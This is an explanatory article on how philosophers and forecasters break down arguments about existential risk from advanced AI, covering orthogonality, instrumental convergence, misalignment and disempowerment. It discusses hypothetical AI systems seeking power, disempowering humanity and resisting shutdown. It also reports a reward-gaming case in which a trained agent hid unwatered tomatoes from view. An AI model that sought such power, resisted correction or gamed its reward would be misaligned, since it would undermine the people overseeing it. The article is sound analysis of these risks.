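# Conceptual analysis and argument decomposition in assessing risk from advanced AI

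## Why AI risk is assessed by argument, and the concepts this requires

Conceptual analysis specifies what a term means, and argument decomposition splits a conclusion into parts that people can judge separately. Researchers assessing the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use both because the outcomes they fear most, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, have never happened and so have no measurable frequency. They rely instead on arguments, some for high risk and some for low. Over the past two decades, philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have developed ways to make those arguments easier to check.

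### Why past cases do not settle the question

A car insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a reference class, and the more closely the case resembles the class, the more reliable the estimate. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a catastrophe caused by AI has no usable reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps forecasters with what they most need to know, which is whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether its makers could lose control of it.

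Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used reference classes to estimate a starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes were chosen and how they were combined. Freitas Groff reads this as a non-speculative case for concern, and it may be one. But the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of classes, and someone has to argue for that choice.

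No one has observed either AI or an asteroid impact end civilisation. Astronomers can still estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them using a physical relation between the energy of impacts and their frequency. The risk from AI depends on how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no one has a similarly trustworthy model of either.

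More data would help in assessing the risk from advanced AI, but the decisive data would arrive too late. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error is no use against any threat to humanity's survival, because the first error would be final. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a milder problem they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Experiments on today's systems ease the dilemma only to the extent that those systems resemble the far more capable ones in question, and this resemblance has to be argued for because the more capable systems do not yet exist.

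AI experts and people with good forecasting records disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

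They conclude that such numbers should not guide public policy. It follows that a number is worth little until someone shows the reasoning behind it. Their conclusion doesn't imply that the risk is small, and they offer no proof that it is.

### An argument and its parts

Take the following argument, which is cruder than anything a specialist would defend:

1. AI will become far more capable than people.
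2. If AI becomes far more capable than people, people will lose control.
3. So people will lose control.

Lines 1 and 2 are premises, the statements an argument assumes to support its conclusion. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. An argument can be valid even if its premises are absurd. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Nobody disputes that this argument is valid, so the disagreement is about whether it is sound.

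*AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), centres on a closely related argument. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one premise, and the paper examines the ways of doing so.

But rejecting a premise does not refute the conclusion. Even if AI never becomes far more capable than people, people might still lose control, for instance by putting millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons, a possibility Cappelen and colleagues take seriously. So the argument "AI will not become far more capable than people, therefore people will keep control" is invalid, even if one accepts line 2.

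Few people are certain of either premise. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, stated as a probability, and it depends on what the person knows at the time. Bostrom gives an example: before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but it was reasonable to treat it as a risk given what people knew then.

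Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in premise 1. Premise 2 requires a conditional probability, which is the probability of one claim assuming that another is true. Suppose they give a probability of 0.3 that people lose control, assuming that AI becomes far more capable than they are. (Both figures are made up to show the arithmetic.) The probability that AI becomes far more capable *and* people lose control is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A claim that joins other claims with "and" is called a conjunction, and it can never be more probable than its least probable part.

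A disjunction is a claim of the "or" form, and it is at least as probable as its most probable part. Losing control is a disjunction in this example: either people lose it with far more capable AI around, or they lose it although AI never gets that far. If the same person puts the chance of losing control without far more capable AI at 0.05, the total is

P(people lose control) = (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20.

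Multiplying the probabilities of the two premises therefore gives only a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. Treating 0.18 as the whole risk assumes that the other route has a probability of zero. That hardly matters in this example, but it would matter much more if there were many other routes or if they were likely. Writers call an account of catastrophe conjunctive if it needs all of several conditions to hold, and disjunctive if it needs only one.

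The word "if" in a premise can also be misread. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. On that reading, the same person's credence in premise 2 would be 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58, nearly twice the conditional probability of 0.3, because the premise would be true in every future where AI stays less capable. Someone who reported 0.58 for premise 2 and multiplied it by 0.6 would get 0.35 and overstate the risk from this route by almost a factor of two. Careful authors therefore ask for each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened.

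### Conceptual, empirical and normative premises

Two people who disagree about premise 2 may be disagreeing about what a word means, about a fact, or about what would be bad, and finding out which saves time.

A conceptual premise is about what a term covers or what follows from a definition. For example, "far more capable" could mean faster, better at every task, or better at the tasks that bring power. It is also unclear whether people have "lost control" if they could still switch a system off but never would. Such questions are answered with definitions and counterexamples, not experiments, and often an author can simply stipulate an answer. But a definition of "far more capable" strong enough to make premise 2 obvious also makes premise 1 harder to believe. The definition of the conclusion matters too, and Cappelen and colleagues note that a stricter notion of doom makes doom less probable.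 They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful human choice as failures to survive, but not the case in which AI systems hold political control and still let people run their own lives.

An empirical premise is about how the world is or will be, and observation can settle it, at least in principle. Premise 1 is mostly of this kind. For now, evidence about a future system has to be indirect, and it comes from trends in what AI can do, investment in AI, and how current systems behave in tests.

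Premise 2 is more mixed, and the usual case for it draws on two ideas, misalignment and instrumental convergence. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals its designers did not intend, or if its goals lead it to behave in ways they did not intend. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as power or resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Together, these ideas suggest that a system with almost any unintended goal might have reason to take power from people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells a thought experiment credited to Marvin Minsky, in which a system assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the proof. It is close to a conceptual truth that resources help with most goals, but a person can accept this without accepting the empirical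 prediction that the systems companies actually build will pursue a goal single-mindedly enough to seize resources.

A normative premise is about what is good, bad or required. The three-line argument has none, so it ends in a forecast rather than a recommendation. To conclude that anyone should act on the forecast, one must add at least the premise that it would be bad for people to lose control. Authors often put such premises inside definitions, where readers can miss them. For example, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise, and "potential" here means potential for something worth having. Bostrom noticed that his own work, by counting sudden extinction as a disaster, assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Hardly anyone will object to that assumption, but people do object to others, such as the view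 that it is always good for humans to stay in charge. Data alone will not settle a normative premise. People test it against their judgements about particular cases and their other principles, and they may still disagree even when they agree on every fact.

### From prose arguments to numbered premises

The worry is much older than these methods. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks, traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and, among scientists, to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good made the argument that later authors built on. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

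Kasirzadeh credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with opening the discussion of superintelligence as a threat after 2000, in informal writing, and Bostrom with making it systematic. Both argued in prose. Yudkowsky had already reasoned in a 1996 essay, which he later marked obsolete, that if computing speed doubles every two years of work, and AI systems do that work and run faster after each doubling, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, so infinitely many fit into four years. In a short paragraph on badly programmed superintelligence, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that its builders might mistakenly give it a goal that it can best reach by wiping out the human race, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". That last clause is a disputed premise, which is easy to miss in running prose.

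The philosopher David Chalmers wanted such assumptions in plain view. If one writes out a speculative thesis as premises and a conclusion, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued, one can see what opponents must deny and then weigh what the denial costs them. He began with definitions. "AI" is artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly compressed form, the argument runs:

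1. Barring defeaters, there will be AI within centuries.
2. Barring defeaters, if there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Barring defeaters, if there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So, barring defeaters, there will be AI++ within centuries, give or take.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to forbid the research. Chalmers deliberately avoided defining it as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial.

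Chalmers argues for each premise separately. He gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that people will be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Premise 2 rests on the claim that someone will produce AI by an "extendible" method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, and Chalmers doubts that brain simulation alone is extendible.

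Chalmers supports premise 3 with a precise version of Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the amount by which its intelligence exceeds its creator's. Suppose that every system in the series can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Then, by mathematical induction, the series never ends unless a defeater stops it, and enough steps of δ add up to AI++. Much of this is definition and logic, but the argument depends on an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

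The thesis may be false. Chalmers considers a case in which a gain of 10% in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains never stop, but they compound to only about 21%, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. The argument also faces a conceptual difficulty. A series that grows by equal steps on one scale of intelligence may not do so on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the argument needs a scale that fits what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that defences such as Chalmers's depend on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers had already allowed for an objection of this kind. Setting out the argument in numbered steps does not settle who is right about growth, but it makes clear that this is the question they need to argue about.

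Chalmers's conclusion is roughly premise 1 of the three-line example, and it leaves open whether people would then lose control. He also gave a credence for part of the argument, somewhat over one half for human-level AI before 2100. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a credence for each of six premises that lead to existential catastrophe. More recently, AI developers have started using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is about a particular system, often one that already exists, so developers can test some of the premises directly.

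## Fixing the meaning of key terms

Numbering the premises of an argument does not help if a word changes meaning from one line to the next. Philosophers call this equivocation, and it makes an invalid argument look valid.

1. Find the word that carries the argument. It usually appears in two premises, or in a premise and the conclusion, and the inference depends on it.
2. List the senses in which people use it.
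3. Read every premise under each sense, and ask whether it is still believable.
4. Look for one sense that makes all the premises believable. If there isn't one, repair the argument, for example by adding a premise that connects the senses, or reject it.

Most of the work is reading every premise under each sense of a key term. A premise often seems obvious only because the reader has in mind a sense that doesn't fit the other premises.

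### "Intelligence" in the standard argument

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, applied this kind of test to what they take to be the standard argument for existential risk from AI:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

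They call premise 1 the singularity claim. Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's level of intelligence does not limit its possible goals. The name refers to axes at right angles, with intelligence on one and goals on the other. On this view, a brilliant system could care only about counting grains of sand.

"Intelligence" carries the argument, and Bostrom explained it differently in different places. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. When he introduced the orthogonality thesis, however, he took intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is working out how to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon call these general and instrumental intelligence. Reading both premises under both senses, they get this result:

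| Sense | Premise 1 (realistic and out of control) | Premise 2 (can go with any goals) |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful, since a general intellect could reconsider its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, since a system that only solves its given task stays within it | Plausible |

Both premises are plausible only if premise 1 is about general intelligence and premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, but then the argument is invalid. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence does not make it valid, because premise 2 would then hold for only that part, while the system in premise 1 has the rest as well.

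The two "doubtful" entries need defending. For general intelligence, Müller and Cannon argue that someone brought up to value nothing but paperclips could consider whether paperclips were worth such devotion, and give them up. A system that exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do that too. One could reply that such a system would be unable to reflect on its goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised goals. But people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so Müller and Cannon think that any of these replies needs a substantial new argument to support it.

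As an example of instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon point to programs that play Go far better than any person and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could work this out would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

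Within months, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system built to make as many paperclips as possible has a use for knowledge of power supplies, human psychology and even ethics. Häggström accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, but denies that it would usually change the goal as a result. The system needs a standard to compare making paperclips with, say, preserving ecosystems, and while it is still deciding, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

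Häggström describes one exception, in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if the captive adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captive agrees because this yields more paperclips. So it can change its goal, but its reasons for doing so come from the goal it already has.

Häggström also finds the word "accessible" ambiguous in the objection. A thought might be accessible to a system in the sense that the system can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the system can conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But a more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone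 would leave the number of wins unchanged, then the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false, and the Go player would be right not to conclude it.

That reply rests on the assumption that "bad" has no meaning independent of the system's goal, which Häggström concedes might be wrong. His case would fail if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but does not rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk rather than removing it. Even if all three claims were true, human survival would not be guaranteed. If morality required maximising pleasure, a perfectly moral system might turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure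 per kilogram.

Häggström is more convincing than Müller and Cannon on the charge of equivocation. Müller and Cannon use "general intelligence" to mean competence in many domains combined with a tendency to revise one's final goals. Premise 1 requires only the competence, and premise 2 amounts to the claim that the competence need not come with the tendency. So both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense, broad competence at achieving goals. This sense is close to a definition that Müller and Cannon quote as an example of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". A Go program does not meet that definition, which is partly why it is harmless.

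People sometimes revise their goals, which shows that intelligence permits revision, but premise 2 is false only if intelligence requires it. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion in which Müller and Cannon answered critics, one commenter noted that humans all have much the same kind of mind, yet have held steadily to goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating whole peoples. Müller and Cannon said they read the orthogonality thesis as implying that a system cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. But Bostrom's thesis is about which goals a system can have, and, as another commenter replied, a system can consider a proposition without being motivated by it.

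Removing the equivocation does not make the argument a good one, though. In the same discussion, the two philosophers confirmed that by "would be out of human control" they meant that it definitely would be. A critic had objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be. Premise 2 has a similar problem with "can". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that dangerous goals are possible in principle, and then proceeding as if they had shown that such goals are likely. To establish a risk worth worrying about, the argument needs another premise, that there is a substantial chance of someone building a system with both the broad competence and a dangerous goal. Analyzing the word "intelligence" cannot establish this premise.

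Müller and Cannon make explicit the often unstated assumption that a highly capable system's final goals would survive its own reflection. They also warn that they may be wrong, and say that existential risk from AI is worth investigating regardless.

### "Misalignment"

If the missing premise is about dangerous goals, it would naturally be stated in terms of misalignment. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that authors define this term differently. Ngo and Bales apply it to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith applies it only to unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives.

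These definitions give different results in simple cases. A system that aims to seize a power station but never gets the chance has a misaligned goal but no misaligned behaviour. If a criminal builds a system to steal money and it does so, its goal is undesirable but its behaviour is what its designer intended. A medical program that misreads a scan and recommends the wrong operation could kill someone without being misaligned in either sense, because nothing is wrong with its objective.

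A bigger problem for the argument is that misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It has an undesirable goal, so it is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. This matters for an argument that he finds in several authors:

1. People will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI systems.
2. Misaligned systems would probably pursue some things, such as power, so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.
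3. So a wide range of AI systems would probably do so.

In the green-tea sense, premise 1 is close to certain, since no one expects designers to get every value exactly right, but premise 2 is hard to believe. Thorstad suggests two stronger senses that would make premise 2 plausible. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system cares far less than it should about some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss of human power. But in either of these senses, premise 1 is no longer close to certain, and it requires an argument that people will deploy systems this badly misaligned. Thorstad grants that training often produces milder failures. For example, one agent that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But he denies that such cases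 show misalignment will become catastrophic in more capable systems.

Even so, a small error is not always safe. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a system values the first cup of green tea at one unit, almost exactly as its designers do, and counts human disempowerment as a loss of a million units. If it values every further cup as much as the first, then slightly more than a million extra cups outweigh the loss, and the system has a reason to disempower people to get them. If the value of further cups tails off, so that no amount of tea is ever worth more than a thousand units, then tea can never outweigh the loss. "Slightly misaligned" is therefore reassuring only if the error stays slight when the value is added up over all the tea the system could bring about, and a small error on a single cup is little evidence of that.

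Carlsmith avoids some of this trouble by focusing on systems that seek power in unintended ways rather than on misalignment in general. A misaligned system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not try to keep that power when people intervene.

### "Disempowerment"

Thorstad's stronger senses both refer to human disempowerment, which is no clearer a term. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales starts from a simple argument. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it. AI systems will gain power, so others, probably including humans, will lose it.

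This argument depends on the word "power", which has at least two senses. *Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. The first premise is plausible for *power over*, since a party that gains illegitimate power over someone does so at that person's expense. It is false for *power to*, because a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and able to do much more than before, while the patients can do more as well. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to gain power is that power helps with many different goals, and that reason concerns *power to*. No single sense supports both premises, so this time the charge of equivocation is correct.

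Bales repairs the argument in two ways. The first is to argue that AI systems which want to achieve things would also seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This works best for systems that are strong enough to control people, but not so strong that they have nothing to gain from human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. It also works best if force serves such systems better than trade. Bales doubts that we can assume this, because war harms even the winner and people would probably fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

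Under the other repair, AI systems might harm people without controlling them, by taking land, energy and materials that people need, much as someone who poisons a river harms those downstream without giving them orders. The danger is greatest if the systems have goals so large and long-lasting that no amount of resources is enough, since systems with modest goals would probably have modest needs.

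Writers also use "disempowerment" to mean different outcomes. Bales distinguishes three kinds. *Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach's power over players who have agreed to it is legitimate, so it does not disempower them. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful work. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

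In one of his cases, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humanity is disenfranchised, since it has no say in almost everything that happens from then on, but people can still live good lives and no AI system tells them what to do. Cappelen and colleagues would presumably call this survival. Someone who has this case in mind and gives "disempowerment" a high probability does not disagree with someone who has famine in mind and gives it a low one.

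Authors also differ on whether to include extinction. Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, while Bales sets it aside as a separate subject. Bales also covers only takeovers in which AI systems actively seize power, not a gradual loss of human influence. Comparing their probabilities, or anyone else's, therefore requires first checking which outcomes each author counts.

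### Stipulating a new term

Sorting through the senses of an ordinary word takes time, and readers may slip back into the wrong one. The alternative is to make up a term and say exactly what it covers. Carlsmith does this because he finds that people use "AGI" (short for artificial general intelligence) and "human-level AI" in too many ways. Sometimes, he jokes, "AGI" means only the big AI thing that everyone else is talking about. He uses "APS system" for an AI system that meets three conditions:

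- *Advanced capability.* It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* The models it plans with are accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

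AlphaGo, the Go program that Müller and Cannon discuss, plans in pursuit of an objective, but it lacks strategic awareness because its models represent only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as planning unless it chooses its outputs to further objectives of its own. Strategic awareness also covers most of what Müller and Cannon meant by looking beyond the game, and a system can have it whether or not it would ever reconsider its goals. People can therefore argue about whether anyone will build APS systems without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

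Defining the term also lets Carlsmith require only what his argument needs. An APS system does not have to outperform people at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Nor does he assume that a system's objectives are simple, constant or long-term, or that it maximises anything. Critics of older arguments had attacked all of these assumptions.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the definition is still vague in places. One reader might take "some set of tasks" to mean hacking alone, while another might include science and military strategy. Which tasks bring power also changes as society and technology change. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. A system counts as planning if what it does is close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans, and Carlsmith isn't sure whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft,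 meets this standard. He says confusion about concepts like these is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

He also deliberately sets a low capability threshold for APS systems, so some of them might not be threatening. He knows of no threshold that would separate all dangerous systems from all harmless ones, and he doubts that one exists. The probability that someone builds an APS system is therefore different from the probability that someone builds a system able to overpower humanity, and treating them as the same reintroduces the equivocation.

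### How definitions move forecasts

Forecasting sites have to define their terms, because someone must eventually decide whether a forecast came true. Metaculus, for example, has separate questions for the first "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stronger one. By October, Metaculus showed 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. One news story could therefore accurately report that forecasters expect "AGI" in 2027, and another that they expect it in 2030.

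The weaker milestone, set by Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, requires one system that can handle many kinds of problem, not a bundle of specialised ones, though a confident and credible statement from the developers can be enough to settle the question. *When will the first general AI system be devised* also requires a single system, but that system must reliably pass for human in a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio, while judges ask it difficult questions. It must also be able to assemble a detailed model car and score highly on tests of coding and academic knowledge. Someone who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics could reasonably put these milestones many years apart.

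The gap between the definitions changes over time. In June 2026, Metaculus forecast the two milestones for 23 June 2028 and February 2033, more than four and a half years apart. By October the gap was a little over three years. Different people may also have answered each question. Still, the October gap was larger than the change in either forecast since June.

Adding such forecasts together can give strange results. The October list gave a median of 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence at about January 2030, ten months before the "first general AI system". Medians from separate questions need not add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general system. The definitions may also explain part of the discrepancy, since a superintelligence that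 existed only on computers might be unable to build a model car. None of these dates is a forecast for APS systems, because the milestones don't require a system to have its own objectives or to understand how power would help it.

### What clarification cannot settle

Finding an equivocation in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. Bales found one, then gave two better arguments for the same conclusion. He then listed ten claims those arguments rely on, though not all of them have to be true. They include claims that some AI systems will have large and long-lasting goals, that such systems will outnumber people and outperform them at relevant tasks, that people will give them a great deal of power, and that force will serve them better than cooperation.

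Most of these are claims about future technology and the world around it, and Bales thinks philosophers are often badly placed to judge them. He concludes that the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. Two people who accept every distinction he draws could still put the chance of disempowerment at 1% and 50%, because they expect different things of the systems companies will build.

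## Writing out the premises and testing the inference

An argument's conclusion may not follow even when its terms are clearly defined. To check whether it does, a reader first has to do what philosophers call reconstruction, which means writing the argument out, including whatever its author left unsaid.

1. State the conclusion, including how strong it is. "AI could cause a catastrophe" needs much less support than "AI will probably cause a catastrophe".
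2. List the premises that the author states.
3. Add any unstated premises that the conclusion needs in order to follow.
4. Where the text allows several readings, choose the strongest one that its author could accept.
5. Check that each premise is as strong as the conclusion needs, and no stronger.

Step 3 can be done trivially, since any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". But this only repeats the inference. A useful added premise is one that people could argue about separately. Step 4 matters because refuting a weak version of an argument does not show that the strong version fails.

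### Three strengths of instrumental convergence

The argument from power-seeking, which says that AI systems would disempower humanity in their pursuit of power, relies on instrumental convergence. Bostrom's 2012 definition of that idea contains two claims joined by the word "implying": certain things help with a wide range of final goals, implying that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these claims and adds a third, which he thinks the argument really needs:

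- *Goal Realization.* Some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

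Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit, because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Goal Pursuit also does not imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an agent can pursue something without being willing to do anything to get more of it. Thorstad pursues money, in that he hopes his employer will pay him every month. But few people rob banks to get money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find ruling the world unappealing.

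Adding the missing premises gives something like this:

1. Power would help a wide range of AI systems achieve their goals.
2. These systems will do whatever best serves all their goals taken together.
3. For many of them, the benefits of seeking some power outweigh everything they would lose by it.
4. So many of them will seek power.
5. For many of them, the benefits still outweigh the losses when the power is enough to disempower humanity permanently.
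6. So many of them will seek that much power.

Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, and line 6 follows from lines 2 and 5. Line 1, Goal Realization, is not needed for either inference. At most, it is a reason to believe lines 3 and 5, and the bank robbery shows that it is not a sufficient one. Thorstad also notes that AI systems may not pursue goals in the way line 2 describes, but he leaves that objection aside.

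It is fair to ask defenders for these extra premises, since many define instrumental convergence as a claim about usefulness alone. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini define it this way, then write that the thesis "seems to suggest" that many AI systems will develop the useful subgoals. The word "suggest" stands in for the premises needed to get from line 1 to line 4.

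In one respect, though, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is stronger than the argument needs. It covers a wide range of agents, while the corresponding premise in Carlsmith's argument says only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. Suppose, for example, that companies build 100 systems and each has a 1% chance of seeking enough power to disempower humanity. No single system is likely to do so, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chances would not be independent for real systems that share training methods, and the other 99 systems might help people stop the one that tried. Still, a defender can give up the claim about "a wide range" of agents and keep much of the argument.

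Thorstad points out that defenders also use instrumental convergence to explain why alignment is hard. If power is attractive to a system with almost any useful goal, developers cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different goal. A defender who claims only that a few goals are dangerous needs another reason to expect developers to end up with one of them.

### How defenders can reply

Defenders of the argument can say that Thorstad's example assumes what is in dispute. He leaves the bank alone because he cares about people, but the argument is about misaligned systems, which may not care about people. Thorstad answers with his point about green tea, that a misaligned system may be only slightly misaligned.

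Bales and colleagues describe a motive that is missing from the bank robbery example. A system might disempower people to take resources they rely on, but also to stop them from interfering with its goals, for instance by shutting it down. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne develop a similar thought in a reply to critics of their work on survival stories. One critic, Rory Svarc, observed that states seek power without wiping each other out, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people in other states. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the point but give two reasons why AI might be different. First, states deter one another because they are roughly comparable in strength, whereas people may be unable to deter systems vastly more powerful than they are. Second, AI systems may face hostile conditions, with people repeatedly replacing them with better models, taking the products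 of their labour and frustrating most of their goals.

Thorstad stipulated that he would get away with the bank robbery, so the point about deterrence does not apply to it. The point about hostile conditions does apply, because someone whom the bank's owners were about to kill and replace might have fewer scruples about robbing them. Extending this to AI requires two further premises, that people will treat AI systems this badly and that the systems would respond as a person might, and each needs its own support.

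The best reply is to weaken the conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses only the premise that agents with most possible goals tend to seek power by default. If the orthogonality thesis is true and a system's goals are hard to verify before deployment, no one should be extremely confident that a new system lacks this tendency. If a superhuman system with the tendency would pose a catastrophic risk, building a superhuman system is risky, even if nobody can say that disaster is likely. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the argument, because alignment may not be hard.

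Bales and colleagues likewise say that readers should take such arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk to above 10%, and someone whose estimate is only slightly higher than that can think that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is probably false.

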